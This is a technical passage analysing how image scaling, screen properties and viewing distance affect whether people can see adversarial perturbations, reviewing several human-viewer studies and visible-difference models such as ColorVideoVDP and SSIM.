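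The scaling method can make one part of an adversarial perturbation easier to see and another part harder. Repeating pixels keeps the finest part at full strength. The wrongly shaded squares stand out on a plain sky, but in a textured area the photograph's own block edges may hide them. If the perturbation also contains a faint, coarse shape, such as the outline of another animal, the blocks may hide that shape as they hid Lincoln. Interpolation weakens the fine part and removes the blocks, so the coarse shape may become easier to recognise. I infer this from portraits that contained no adversarial changes, and I expect the effect to vary a good deal in size between pictures.

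Harmon's other experiments suggest that recognition is fragile at such low resolutions. Twenty-eight people tried to name 14 block portraits from a list of 28 colleagues and were right 48% of the time. Harmon then moved the grid by half a square to the right, down or both, which kept the number of squares the same but changed how they fell across the eyes and mouth. With the best position for each face, accuracy rose to 95%.

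### Where software enlarges pictures without saying so

Someone who opens a 32-pixel file rarely chooses a scaling method, and often doesn't know that any scaling has happened.

Images are most commonly enlarged by web browsers, which interpolate smoothly on dense screens unless the page specifies pixel repetition. If a browser uses bilinear interpolation at a factor of two, the ±8 checkerboard becomes ±2 on a 4K monitor but stays at ±8 on an ordinary one. Many laptops use a factor of 1.25 or 1.5, at which repetition produces blocks of unequal width and interpolation produces a blur that varies from pixel to pixel.

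Plotting libraries enlarge pictures to fill the space reserved for a figure. With its default settings, Matplotlib, the most common Python plotting library, draws a single square image about 370 pixels high, which is more than 11 times the original height of a CIFAR-10 picture. Recent versions repeat pixels for enlargements this large but interpolate for some smaller ones, so resizing the figure can change the method as well as the scale.

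Authors set the width of a picture on a PDF page, and readers set the zoom. A CIFAR-10 picture set 2 cm wide spans 1.9° from 60 cm at 100% zoom, so its finest stripes are at 8.4 cycles per degree. At 200% zoom they are at 4.2, and by Haun's formula the threshold falls from 1.3% to 0.5%. PDF programs also enlarge images differently. Readers asked to confirm that two pictures in a paper look identical are therefore comparing them under slightly different conditions.

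Crowdsourcing pages, which show images to paid online participants, usually enlarge small images on purpose. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, showed attacked CIFAR-10 images at their original size and enlarged two and four times. On the 24-inch monitor at 60 cm, the finest stripes at these three sizes would have frequencies of 19, 9.4 and 4.7 cycles per degree. A contrast of 13.5% is about 1, 8 and 24 times the threshold at those frequencies. Sharif and colleagues report only combined results for all three sizes, so readers cannot tell whether size affected the answers.

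### How people saw the pictures behind CIFAR-10H

CIFAR-10H, the best-known collection of human answers to CIFAR-10 pictures, contains 511,400 judgements of the 10,000 test images, about 50 for each. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) used it to train classifiers on the spread of people's answers instead of a single correct label. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes people disagree. In describing the images, they give the size as 32 × 32 pixels and do not mention enlargement.

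A later paper on the same data, *Capturing human categorization of natural images* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020), reports that people saw the pictures on a web page at 160 × 160 pixels, five times their original width and height. The paper gives the enlargement method as Lanczos in its results section but as bicubic in its methods section. Lanczos is a smooth interpolation that uses more neighbouring pixels than bicubic. The discrepancy makes little difference here, since either method would leave a single-pixel checkerboard with roughly 60% of the amplitude it would have if each pixel were simply repeated.

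On average, people agreed with the official label 95% of the time. Battleday and colleagues write that most of the images are identifiable "once upsampled". The 95% therefore applies to smooth enlargements, and agreement might be lower if people saw the same files at their original size or enlarged into visible blocks.

Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, asked 248 people to give probabilities for 1,000 of these pictures, most of which the earlier viewers had disagreed about. They copied the 160-pixel Lanczos display to make their results comparable, and they acknowledge that it makes the pictures less ambiguous. *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (2022) collected another set of labels by asking people to set ten sliders for each picture. Its description of the procedure gives the pay and the number of ratings per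 picture but not the display size, so anyone who combines the two sets of labels may be mixing responses to pictures that were displayed differently.

*How Deep is the Feature Analysis underlying Rapid Visual Categorization?* (2016) reports an online experiment in which 281 participants viewed ImageNet photographs at 256 × 256 pixels. Participants had to use Firefox or Chrome on a non-mobile device, which ruled out phones but not differences in viewing distance or monitor.

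| Display | Angle on the 24-inch monitor at 60 cm | Finest stripes in the source (cycles per degree) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, 32 pixels enlarged to 160 | 4.2° | 3.8 |
| ImageNet photographs at 256 pixels | 6.8° | 19 |

The CIFAR-10H picture is the smaller of the two on screen, but its finest possible pattern is five times coarser than the other's. Judging how visible a pixel-scale perturbation will be therefore requires knowing the number of source pixels as well as the picture's size on screen.

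### What happens when software shrinks a large photograph

Software shrinks large images at least as often as it enlarges small ones. A phone photograph 4,000 pixels wide has to shrink to a quarter of its width to fit a 1,000-pixel window. Good software does this by averaging, so each screen pixel is the mean of a 4 × 4 block of source pixels.

If an attack moves each pixel up or down by 8 at random, averaging a 4 × 4 block partly cancels the changes, as viewing from a distance does, and the block's average typically changes by 2. A checkerboard of +8 and −8 cancels completely, because every 4 × 4 block contains eight of each. A 3 × 3 block has five of one and four of the other, so averaging leaves a checkerboard of ±0.9, which rounds to ±1.

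Faster methods give different results because they ignore many source pixels. Simple bilinear shrinking uses only the four source pixels nearest to each new position. Nearest-neighbour shrinking keeps one pixel from each block of sixteen and discards the rest.

| Shrinking to a quarter of the width | Random changes of ±8 | Checkerboard of ±8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 16 pixels | typically 2 | disappears |
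| Average of the nearest 4 pixels | typically 4 | disappears |
| One pixel kept from each block | 8 | whole area shifts by 8 |

The last entry results from the spacing of the kept pixels. Every fourth pixel in a row of a checkerboard has the same sign, so keeping only those pixels removes the pattern and makes the area uniformly lighter or darker. With a factor of three, neighbouring kept pixels have opposite signs, so the full ±8 checkerboard returns at the new size. This is a form of aliasing, which can also produce broad bands that are not in the original file when the factor is not a whole number.

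Most software averages the code values instead of the light. A black-and-white checkerboard averages to a code value of about 128, but the average of its light corresponds to about 188. For a perturbation of up to ±16 on mid-grey, the difference is only about one code value. In the shadows, even a perturbation of ±8 matters, since on a grey of 16 the average light corresponds to a code value of 17.4. Software that averages code values therefore removes the slight brightening that a fine pattern causes, while that brightening still reaches a viewer who steps back from the full-size picture.

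A viewer and a model may also receive the same picture at different resolutions, because programs often resize an image before displaying it or feeding it to a model.

### Can one budget for two resolutions mean one level of visibility?

The finest patterns are easier to see in a small image that has been enlarged than in a large one that has not, at least as people usually display these pictures. On the 24-inch monitor at 60 cm, single-pixel stripes on mid-grey reach Haun's threshold at about 0.2 code values in a CIFAR-10 image enlarged tenfold, which is less than the smallest change an 8-bit file can store. In an ImageNet photograph that has not been enlarged, they reach it at about 8 code values, or about 2 if the higher estimate of the limit of sight is correct. The usual perturbation budgets widen this gap because they allow 8 code values for the small images and only 4 for the large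 ones.

Enlarging both pictures ten times would remove the difference, but the ImageNet photograph would then be 2,240 pixels wide, which is wider than the monitor. Showing both at their original size would also equalise the frequencies, but the smaller picture would be smaller than a fingernail, and few people would want to judge it at that size.

A common budget is easier to justify when the perturbation is coarse. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 values per colour channel, according to Krizhevsky's description of the files, and a 224-pixel photograph has 49 times as many. If both are shown at the same width, one CIFAR-10 pixel covers the same area as a 7 × 7 block of the photograph. An attack on the photograph may shift all 49 pixels of a block together by 8, which produces the same contrast and coarseness as shifting the single CIFAR-10 pixel by 8. The budget therefore allows any pattern in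 the large picture that it allows in the small one, and the most visible patterns would be about equally visible in both.

The same budget also allows an attack on the large photograph to use patterns seven times finer, and many attacks on ordinary networks use similarly fine patterns. If such an attack changes the 49 pixels in a block independently, the block's average typically changes by only 8/7, or about 1.1 code values. Shafahi and colleagues observed that attacks on robustly trained networks tend to add the features of another object. These features are often broad enough that resolution matters less. When two images are displayed at the same size, the same ε therefore sets a similar upper limit on visibility, but we can infer little from ε about how close a particular attack comes to that limit.

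In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) writes that researchers usually assume a perturbation of 8/255 should never change what a person thinks a picture shows, but reports two pictures for which a lecture audience made the same mistake as the model. Fort does not give the size of the pictures on the screen. Bartoldson and colleagues, whose viewers labelled attacked CIFAR-10 pictures on a web page in their own homes and offices, do not give a display size either. They say that the effect of mislabelled attacked images on other benchmarks needs further study, and mention ImageNet's higher resolution in particular. Such a study would have to choose a display size for each dataset, and that choice could change the results.

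## What have studies with human viewers found, and under what conditions?

Several hundred people have judged adversarial images in experiments, but hardly any researchers recorded how large the images appeared to the viewers. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, tested viewers in a laboratory and reported the viewing distance. Elsayed and colleagues did the same, but measured which animal viewers chose, not whether they could see the perturbation.

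Most other studies tested people online or did not report where participants sat. *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu et al., 2020) asked people to strengthen a change until they could just notice it. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) showed people photographs one at a time and asked them to pick out the perturbed ones. The paper on M-Attack-V2, a 2026 attack on vision-language models, reported a similar test. Sharif et al., Bartoldson et al. and Fort instead asked people what an attacked picture showed.

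| Study | Viewers | Source image (pixels) | Size on screen | Distance | Display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fezza and colleagues | 18 | 299 × 299 | Apparently not enlarged | "7 times the picture height" | 27-inch Dell U2717D |
| Sen and colleagues | 42 | 299 × 299 | Not stated | Not stated | Own desktop, laptop or tablet |
| Redgrave and Czajka | 330 | 224 × 224 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
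| M-Attack-V2 study | Ten groups, sizes not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sharif and colleagues | 99 | 32 × 32 | 1, 2 and 4 times the original | Not stated | Not stated |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 3 | 32 × 32 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Fort | Lecture audience, size not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

None of the seven gives the brightness of the screen, and only Fezza and colleagues mention controlling the room's light. The tasks and budgets also differed:

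| Study | Task | ε (code values) | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fezza and colleagues | Rate the damage beside the original | Scale not stated | Ratings follow the L2 norm closely and the L-infinity norm poorly |
| Sen and colleagues | Strengthen a change until just noticeable | Set by the viewer | 4 for an attack on a panda, 35 for a small rectangle on a cat |
| Redgrave and Czajka | Say whether an image is perturbed | 1, 2, 4, 8 | Over 80% flagged at 8 |
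| M-Attack-V2 study | Say whether an image is perturbed | 8, 16 | 27.4% flagged at 8, 42% at 16 |
| Sharif and colleagues | Choose a label | 25.5 | 79% correct on an ordinary attack, 36% on one built to mislead people |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | Choose a label | 8 | 727 of 2,629 attacked images judged invalid |
| Fort | Choose a label from a short list | 8 | Audience shared the model's mistake on two images |

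The last three studies tested recognition, so their results say little about visibility.

### The laboratory study and its ambiguous distance

Fezza and colleagues cropped twelve ImageNet photographs to the input size of Inception v3 to avoid resizing them. They attacked each one with six methods at five strengths, producing 360 pictures. Eighteen people, whose eyesight and colour vision they had checked, saw each attacked picture to the right of its original and knew which was which. They rated the damage from 1, "very annoying", to 5, "imperceptible". The average ratings covered the whole scale, with a cluster between 4.5 and 5 that came mainly from DeepFool, whose changes people often could not detect.

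The viewers sat at about seven times the picture height, and "picture" could mean either the photograph or the whole screen. Fezza and colleagues also describe the monitor, a U2717D, as full HD (1920 × 1080 pixels), although that model normally has 2560 × 1440. The table covers every combination of picture height and resolution.

| Meaning of "picture" | Monitor | Distance | Pixels per degree | Nyquist frequency (cycles per degree) | Angle filled by the photograph |
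|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1920 × 1080 | 65 cm | 37 | 18 | 8.2° |
| Photograph | 2560 × 1440 | 49 cm | 37 | 18 | 8.2° |
| Screen | 1920 × 1080 | 2.35 m | 132 | 66 | 2.3° |
| Screen | 2560 × 1440 | 2.35 m | 176 | 88 | 1.7° |

If "the picture" means the photograph, the monitor's resolution doesn't affect the pixels per degree, because the viewer always sits 7 × 299 pixel widths away. Columns of ±8 on mid-grey, which have a contrast of 13.5%, would be slightly above the 12% threshold from Haun's formula and about five times the threshold implied by the higher limit of sight. If "the picture" means the screen, such columns are invisible at any contrast, because even the sharpest-eyed viewers that Ashraf and colleagues tested could see grey stripes only up to about 120 pixels per degree.

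Irregular noise would also become harder to see from 2.35 metres, though the effect would be smaller. Random changes of ±8 on plain grey produce mottling at 2 cycles per degree with a contrast of about 1.5% in the first case, roughly four times the threshold. From 2.35 metres the contrast is 0.3% to 0.4%, about at the threshold.

The citation supports the second reading, 2.35 metres, because Fezza and colleagues took the distance from an International Telecommunication Union recommendation for television pictures, which fill the screen. But at that distance, people would have judged photographs seven to nine centimetres tall from across a room, while the first reading, 49 cm, puts them at an ordinary desk. The difference matters most for the ratings near 5, because being invisible from 49 cm is a much stricter test, and an attack that nobody can see from 2.35 metres may be plain to someone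 at a desk.

The study also doesn't show whether 8/255 is above the visibility threshold, because Fezza and colleagues don't report the average rating for each ε or the pixel scale they used for ε. One of their ε values is 0.03, which is 7.7 code values if pixels run from 0 to 1 and 3.8 if they run from −1 to 1. Another is 3, which exceeds the distance from black to white on either scale and so doesn't limit the perturbation.

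Their firmest finding concerns the norms. They calculated how well the order of the pictures by each measure matched the order by average rating, where 1 means perfect agreement:

| Measure | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| MAD, a model of visible distortion | 0.973 |
| L2 norm | 0.958 |
| PSNR, an engineering measure of error | 0.958 |
| SSIM, a measure of local structure | 0.939 |
| L0 norm (number of changed pixels) | 0.915 |
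| L-infinity norm | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that pixel norms are unsuitable and that measures of image quality are a good alternative. This is convincing for the L-infinity norm but too harsh on the L2 norm, which ranked the pictures better than SSIM did. PSNR depends only on the mean squared change, so it ranks pictures of equal size in the same order as the L2 norm. PSNR scores higher than the L2 norm on another of their tests (0.962 against 0.914), but that result also depends on how well a fitted curve can turn each measure into a rating.

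The figure for the L-infinity norm is low partly because the pictures came from different attacks. Some attacks, like the method behind the panda, change nearly every value by a similar amount, while others make a few large changes and many small ones. The figure would probably have been higher for pictures from a single attack.

### How large a change do people just notice?

Sen and colleagues directly measured how strong a perturbation must be for people to notice it. They recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and showed them pictures of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Participants used the arrow keys to strengthen or weaken a perturbation one step at a time, and stopped when the picture became just noticeably different from the original. To compare the two, they had to remember the original or go back to it.

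Sen and colleagues used four extra trials to check attention. In these, heavy noise appeared suddenly at step 20, and they kept only the 42 people who stopped between steps 18 and 22 in all four. This removed careless participants, but it could not remove people who had dim screens or sat far away, because the noise was obvious even to them.

Each picture has 268,203 stored values. Eight of the ten perturbations moved chosen values towards the middle of the scale, raising dark values and lowering light ones by the same amount. These eight were not attacks. The table combines median thresholds from the 2020 paper and the 2019 version by Sen and colleagues.

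| Picture | Change | Values changed | Just noticeable at (code values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | One-step attack (the original panda method) | Nearly all | 4 |
| Panda | Whole picture moved towards mid-scale | 268,203 | 9.5 |
| Panda | Central 101 × 101 square | 30,603 | 6 |
| Panda | 96 scattered pixels, all channels | 288 | 31 |
| Panda | 288 scattered pixels, red only | 288 | 57.5 |
| Cat | Central 101 × 101 square | 30,603 | 12 |
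| Cat | Central 8 × 12 rectangle | 288 | 35 |
| Cat | 288 scattered pixels, red only | 288 | 62 |
| Cat | 288 values around the eyes, red only | 288 | 37 |

The one-step attack and the whole-picture shift both alter almost every value, so at equal strength they have the same size under any pixel norm. Yet people noticed the attack at less than half the strength of the shift. They also noticed the square on the panda at a lower strength than the same shift applied to the whole picture, although the square changed about a ninth as many values. Sen and colleagues suggest that the panda's black-and-white fur made the edge of the square stand out. About half the participants never noticed a change to the red channel of a single pixel, even at a strength of 128.

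These comparisons are largely reliable even though the screens were not controlled, because each participant saw every perturbation on a single device. A bright monitor or a close chair would have affected all the thresholds, but not equally. From further away, the fine grain of the attack would fade sooner than the solid square, so the ratio between their thresholds depends somewhat on viewing distance.

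The individual numbers depend much more on the viewing conditions. On the 24-inch monitor at 60 cm, random changes of ±4 on a plain mid-grey produce mottling at 2 cycles per degree with a contrast of about 0.7%, twice Haun's threshold. At 1.2 metres, the contrast is about at the threshold. The median of 4 is therefore believable for people at desks, but a group sitting further back or using smaller pictures could well have needed 8. The 2019 version advises readers to zoom in on its figures to see what the participants saw, but doesn't give the amount of zoom.

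The method probably also lowered the measured thresholds, because the altered picture replaced the previous one in the same place, and people easily notice a change that happens while they are watching. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that a real inspector may never see the original.

Their cat picture shows that the opposite error is also possible. Inception v3 began to classify it as a lynx when the small rectangle had changed by 20 code values, but the median participant did not notice the change until it reached 35. A change of 30 would be nearly four times the usual budget of 8, and more than half of these viewers would still miss it.

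### Why did viewers flag 80% of images in one study and 27% in another?

At ε = 8, Redgrave and Czajka's participants flagged over 80% of attacked photographs as perturbed, while participants in the M-Attack-V2 study flagged 27.4%. Taken at face value, these results conflict on whether perturbations of this size are easy to see.

Participants in the two studies received different help. Redgrave and Czajka first showed participants a clean photograph with one attacked at 8, so they had seen the kind of noise to look for. They then showed a pair with an attack at 1, to warn them that some changes would be hard to see. The M-Attack-V2 participants knew that some pictures were perturbed, but the developers don't mention showing them examples.

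The studies also differed in their mix of pictures. Redgrave and Czajka used ten photographs of birds, each in a clean version and in versions attacked at 1, 2, 4 and 8, so 40 of the 50 pictures were perturbed. A participant who saw the same bird five times could also compare the versions from memory. The M-Attack-V2 participants saw 25 perturbed and 25 clean pictures. People who come to expect perturbations will tend to report more of them, including some that aren't there.

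False alarms matter because somebody who answers "perturbed" every time flags 100% of attacked images without seeing any perturbation. The M-Attack-V2 participants were very cautious and flagged only 6.9% of the clean images in the test at 8 and 2% in the test at 16. Many of them may have suspected that an image was perturbed and still answered "clean".

Signal detection theory, a standard method in the study of perception, separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one answer. Its measure of discrimination is

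d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means guessing. The last column below converts d′ into the share of correct answers that the same viewers would give if they leaned towards neither answer.

| Study and budget | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged | d′ | Correct without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
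| M-Attack-V2, ε = 8 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 | 67% |
| M-Attack-V2, ε = 16 | 42% | 2% | 1.85 | 82% |
| Redgrave and Czajka, ε = 8, if false alarms were 48% | 80% | 48% | 0.89 | 67% |
| Redgrave and Czajka, ε = 8, if false alarms were 16% | 80% | 16% | 1.84 | 82% |

These figures are rough because they treat each group as if it were one person, but they still change how to interpret the results. The M-Attack-V2 paper stresses that 58% of the images attacked at a budget of 16 passed as clean. Participants could tell attacked images from clean ones fairly well at that budget, but they set a high bar for calling an image attacked.

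Redgrave and Czajka plot their false-alarm rate but don't give the figure in the text. It was probably well below half. They write that people almost always missed minimally perturbed images, and viewers have no more reason to flag a clean image than one attacked at ε = 1. A rate near 48% would have meant that the two groups were equally good at the task, so a much lower rate suggests that Redgrave and Czajka's participants did see more at ε = 8.

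How much more depends on the exact rate. At 16%, they would have done as well at a perturbation strength of 8 as the M-Attack-V2 participants did at 16, so the gap would correspond to a factor of two in strength. Viewing conditions can easily make that much difference. For irregular noise, doubling the distance or halving the picture's width on screen is enough. Neither study reports its viewing conditions, so they could account for all of the gap or none of it.

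Differences between the attacks are the main rival explanation. In M-Attack-V2's second test, ten people saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16. They were told that exactly half were perturbed and asked to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed, although all 40 were.

| Attack, all at ε = 16 | Share of pictures chosen as perturbed |
|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 54% |
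| M-Attack-V2 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 30% |

These shares average 50% by design, so the 32% shows how visible the attack was relative to the others, not how often people detected it. The shares could have been the same whether all four attacks were obvious or all four were nearly invisible. But the same ten people judged all four, so the large gap between AnyAttack and M-Attack must come mostly from differences in the perturbations. Different attacks could therefore also explain why Redgrave and Czajka's participants saw so much more.

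The subject of the photographs may also have contributed. Birds often appear against sky or water, which have little texture to mask noise. The M-Attack-V2 paper doesn't describe the pictures in its study or give their size in pixels. If those pictures were much more than 224 pixels wide and filled a similar width on the screen, their grain would have been finer and harder to see.

Redgrave and Czajka conclude that attacks at 8 may be too noticeable to count as truly successful. Their results support this for people who have seen examples, expect perturbations and look at bird photographs on a screen like the participants'. Neither study tested people who glance at one picture with no warning.

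### Attacked CIFAR-10 pictures and their labels

The CIFAR-10 studies tested whether people still see the right object. Sharif and colleagues used a budget of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 25.5 code values, more than three times the usual 8. They attacked the robust network of Mądry and colleagues in two ways. One attack kept SSIM, the measure of local structure, as high as possible to make the changes inconspicuous, while the other lowered it to mislead people. Separate groups of 31 to 36 people labelled the clean pictures and each attacked set.

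| Pictures | Correct labels | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91% | 4.45 |
| Attack that preserves structure | 79% | 3.98 |
| Attack that damages structure | 36% | 3.04 |

The 43-point gap between two attacks with the same ε is far too large to come from differences in viewers' screens alone, though these could explain some of it because different people saw each set. In a parallel test with the L2 norm, people labelled 93% of clean pictures correctly, 89% after the first kind of attack and 57% after the second. The L2 distance was 6, a root-mean-square change of about 28 code values for a CIFAR-10 picture.

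The 79% also shows that labels are a poor measure of visibility. Alternating changes of ±25.5 on mid-grey have a contrast of about 41%. By Haun's formula, that is about three times the threshold for the finest stripes when the picture is shown at its original size on the 24-inch monitor at 60 cm, and far more at the two enlarged sizes. Many participants must have seen the noise clearly and still named the object. Sharif and colleagues also write that the attacks "were not completely imperceptible".

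Bartoldson and colleagues studied the 2,629 test images on which an attack with the standard budget of 8 had fooled their best network. Three members of the research group labelled each image and marked their confidence as low or higher, and GPT-4 served as a fourth rater. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the right label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for example because the attack had made a bird look like a plausible deer.

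The 727 invalid images are 28% of the 2,629 tested, but 7% of the whole test set of 10,000. Bartoldson and colleagues calculated their 10% human error rate differently. The three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 images correctly on average, and Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would label the other 7,371 correctly because the network had. That assumption is generous, so the human error rate could be somewhat higher.

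Using GPT-4 as a rater cannot raise the number of invalid images, because another correct vote can only turn an invalid image into a valid one. GPT-4 also received the image file directly, so its votes did not depend on a screen. The three human raters viewed the images on screens in their own homes and offices over several days, so their votes did depend on the display.

Fort showed two attacked images in a lecture at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, in November 2024. The attack had made the model classify a house as a road and the sea as a mountain, and the audience overwhelmingly chose the same wrong answers. Fort argues that such cases should not simply count as failures of the model.

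At best, this shows that the effect can occur. Fort showed two images on which the attack had already succeeded and gave the audience a limited set of classes, so a person who would have said "a blurry building" had to pick something from the list. People in a lecture can also hear each other or see raised hands. Viewing distance varies within the room too, and a person fifteen metres from the projection sees it at a fifth of the angle that a person three metres away does. Agreement across the room would suggest that the perturbation worked through broad shapes rather than fine detail, but Fort does not break the answers down by seat.

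### Showing the clean picture on the same page

Bartoldson and colleagues used a web page that asked people to label each attacked picture and then its clean version, which is an advantage over the other labelling studies. Accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures on average, and at least 21% lower for each of the three people.

The same person judged the clean and attacked versions on the same screen, presumably from the same distance and at the same size. If a 32-pixel picture was too small, too dim or too blurred to recognise, the clean version would have been unrecognisable too. Some CIFAR-10 pictures are hard for anyone to recognise, and without the clean versions, errors on those pictures would have looked like effects of the attack.

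It does not account for the order of the pictures. The attacked picture always came first, so people had already studied the scene when the clean version appeared. A second look could raise accuracy on the clean pictures and so exaggerate the damage. It could also lower that accuracy and understate the damage, if someone who has just seen a dog in the attacked picture keeps seeing it in the clean one. The page also showed each person's score and agreement with the network after every pair of pictures, which could have taught the raters what typical attacks look like.

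The comparison with clean images does not make the result independent of the display, because a display can affect the object and the perturbation differently. For example, if an attack has added the faint outline of a dog to a picture of a horse, smooth enlargement may make the dog easier to see but hardly help viewers recognize the clean horse, which was already easy. The 25% loss of accuracy was measured for three people on their particular screens, and the loss could be smaller or larger on other screens, even if each had its own clean comparison.

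For the same reason, a labelling test does not measure visibility even when raters also see the clean image. All three raters knew that the first picture was the attacked one, and nobody asked whether they could have identified it without that knowledge.

### Thresholds from looking at one's own figures

Some researchers have judged visibility themselves instead of recruiting participants. In *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015), Luo, Boix and colleagues inspected a few hundred ImageNet images attacked at different strengths. They judged that changes from the one-step attack became visible at about 15 code values. For an older attack that concentrates its changes on the main object, the threshold was a maximum change of 100 but an average change of 15. The same average threshold therefore worked for both attacks, which fits Fezza and colleagues' finding that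 the L-infinity norm, which measures the maximum change, is a poor guide to visibility across a mixture of attacks.

Luo and colleagues call these values a rough estimate that depends heavily on the image and the network. The values are close to the 16 at which Kurakin and colleagues expected slight noise at most, and almost four times the 4 at which Sen and colleagues' participants noticed the same kind of attack on the panda. This difference may be partly because Luo and colleagues wanted the strength at which a perturbation was slightly visible in almost all cases, while Sen and colleagues asked for the first noticeable difference in one picture that people could compare with its original. Viewing conditions may also explain part of the gap, since Luo and colleagues don't give their screen, distance or enlargement.

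The choice of threshold affected one of their conclusions. The three networks they tested still classified 10% to 20% of pictures correctly when the attack was no more than slightly visible, so they inferred that not every picture has an imperceptible adversarial version. With a limit of 4, the networks would have classified more pictures correctly, and the same attacks would have looked less dangerous.

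Looking at one's own images is still much better than not looking at them. Fort's note mainly documents a programming error in another group's attack. The code measured each round of changes against the previous attacked image instead of the original, so a budget of 8 could grow to as much as 160 over twenty rounds. Fort prints one result with a change of 83, and the damage is obvious at a glance. Fort found the error by tracking the size of the perturbation while trying to reproduce the attack, but looking at a few of the images would probably have revealed it sooner, on almost any screen.

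## How can visibility be predicted or measured for stated viewing conditions?

Researchers can use a model of human vision to predict whether a perturbation will be visible on a particular screen, or they can test people under controlled, recorded viewing conditions. Using a model is faster and can cover many screens, but testing people can show that the model's prediction was wrong.

Zhang and Wandell's S-CIELAB (1997) was an early method that accounted for viewing distance. It splits each image into light-dark, red-green and blue-yellow channels, blurs each channel by a fixed visual angle, with more blur for the two colour channels, and then computes the colour difference at each pixel. At a greater viewing distance, the same angle covers more pixels, so the blur removes fine grain before the comparison. As *ColorVideoVDP* points out, S-CIELAB's blur does not change with the brightness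 of the image, and the method does not model masking, so it gives grain on a textured lawn the same score as equal grain on a plain wall.

### From an image file to a score

Newer visible-difference models include both effects. *ColorVideoVDP* takes an original and an altered picture and requires a description of the screen and viewing conditions: the screen's width in pixels and centimetres, the viewing distance, the luminance of white and black, the display curve and colours, the room light in lux, and the screen's reflectivity.

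The program first calculates the number of pixels per degree. It then converts code values to light, which for a grey pixel is

L = (L_white − L_black) × E(V) + L_black + L_reflected

where E is the display curve. Suppose a 24-inch monitor has a white of 100 cd/m² and a black of 0.1, and stands in a room with 200 lux. If its matt surface has a reflectivity of 0.01, it reflects 0.64 cd/m². Code values 136 and 120 then give 25.3 and 19.5 cd/m², a contrast of 13.0%. At 60 cm, the monitor has 38 pixels per degree.

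Next, the program separates the light into a grey channel and two colour channels. It splits each channel into bands of spatial frequency by repeatedly blurring and shrinking the picture and keeping the detail each blur removes. Each band holds detail about half as fine as the one before, down to roughly 0.2 cycles per degree. The program then divides the detail by the local average luminance to get its contrast.

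The program multiplies each contrast by the eye's sensitivity at that frequency and luminance, which it takes from *castleCSF*. The result, C′, is roughly the contrast as a multiple of its threshold. The masking step then compares the two pictures:

D = |C′_altered − C′_original|^2.264 / (1 + M)

The program computes the masking signal, M, from the contrast that both pictures share around each pixel, so M is zero on a plain wall and large in grass. If M is 9, the texture reduces the difference to a tenth. Strong colour contrast in a photograph also masks light-dark patterns, but light-dark contrast hardly masks colour patterns. An attack that changes red and green in opposite directions may therefore remain visible in a grey texture that would hide light-dark grain.

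Another formula limits how large any single difference can grow. The program then takes the root mean square of D over all the pixels in each band, and combines the bands and channels with a fourth-power sum, so the largest value dominates. For example, differences of 10 and 5 in two bands combine to 10.2. Averaging over pixels can understate how visible an attack is. If a perturbation shows only in a patch of sky that fills a tenth of the picture, it scores about a third of what it would if it showed everywhere, although a viewer needs only that patch to notice it.

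The output is a quality score:

Q = 10 − 0.044 × D_pooled^0.93

The score is measured in just-objectionable differences (JODs), and a score of 10 means that the pictures are identical. At a score of 9, one JOD lower, 75% of viewers choosing between the two pictures would prefer the original, according to Chapiro, Hanji and colleagues in *Visible Difference Predictors*.

The hand calculation below shows how much the display matters for an attack that covers a plain grey picture with alternating columns of +8 and −8. It treats the stripes as a single band and uses Haun's thresholds instead of *castleCSF*'s, so the real program would give somewhat different scores.

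| Picture, on the monitor described above | Contrast as a multiple of the threshold | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| Own size, 19 cycles per degree | just under 1 | 9.98 |
| Enlarged ten times by repetition, 1.9 cycles per degree | 37 | 4 |

A high score does not mean that a change is invisible. With the published constants, a pattern exactly at its threshold scores about 9.97, and a pattern covering a plain picture needs about six times its threshold contrast to lower the score to 9. Someone who treated 9 as the limit of visibility would therefore approve perturbations that a careful viewer could easily see.

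HDR-VDP-3, a related program, has separate settings for visibility and quality. Its visibility settings produce a map of the share of people likely to notice a difference in each part of the picture (Mantiuk, Hammou and Hanji, 2023, *HDR-VDP-3*). The map is better suited to judging whether an attack is visible, because even a small visible patch shows up on it. According to the HDR-VDP project page, the program's visibility and quality predictions "are not necessarily very well correlated".

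### SSIM and LPIPS

Papers on adversarial attacks more often report SSIM or LPIPS. Both compare two arrays of pixels and require no information about the screen, the room or the viewer.

SSIM slides a small window across both pictures and compares the average, the spread and the pattern of values inside it. Where the averages are equal, the formula reduces to

SSIM = (2 × covariance + 58.5) / (variance of original + variance of altered + 58.5)

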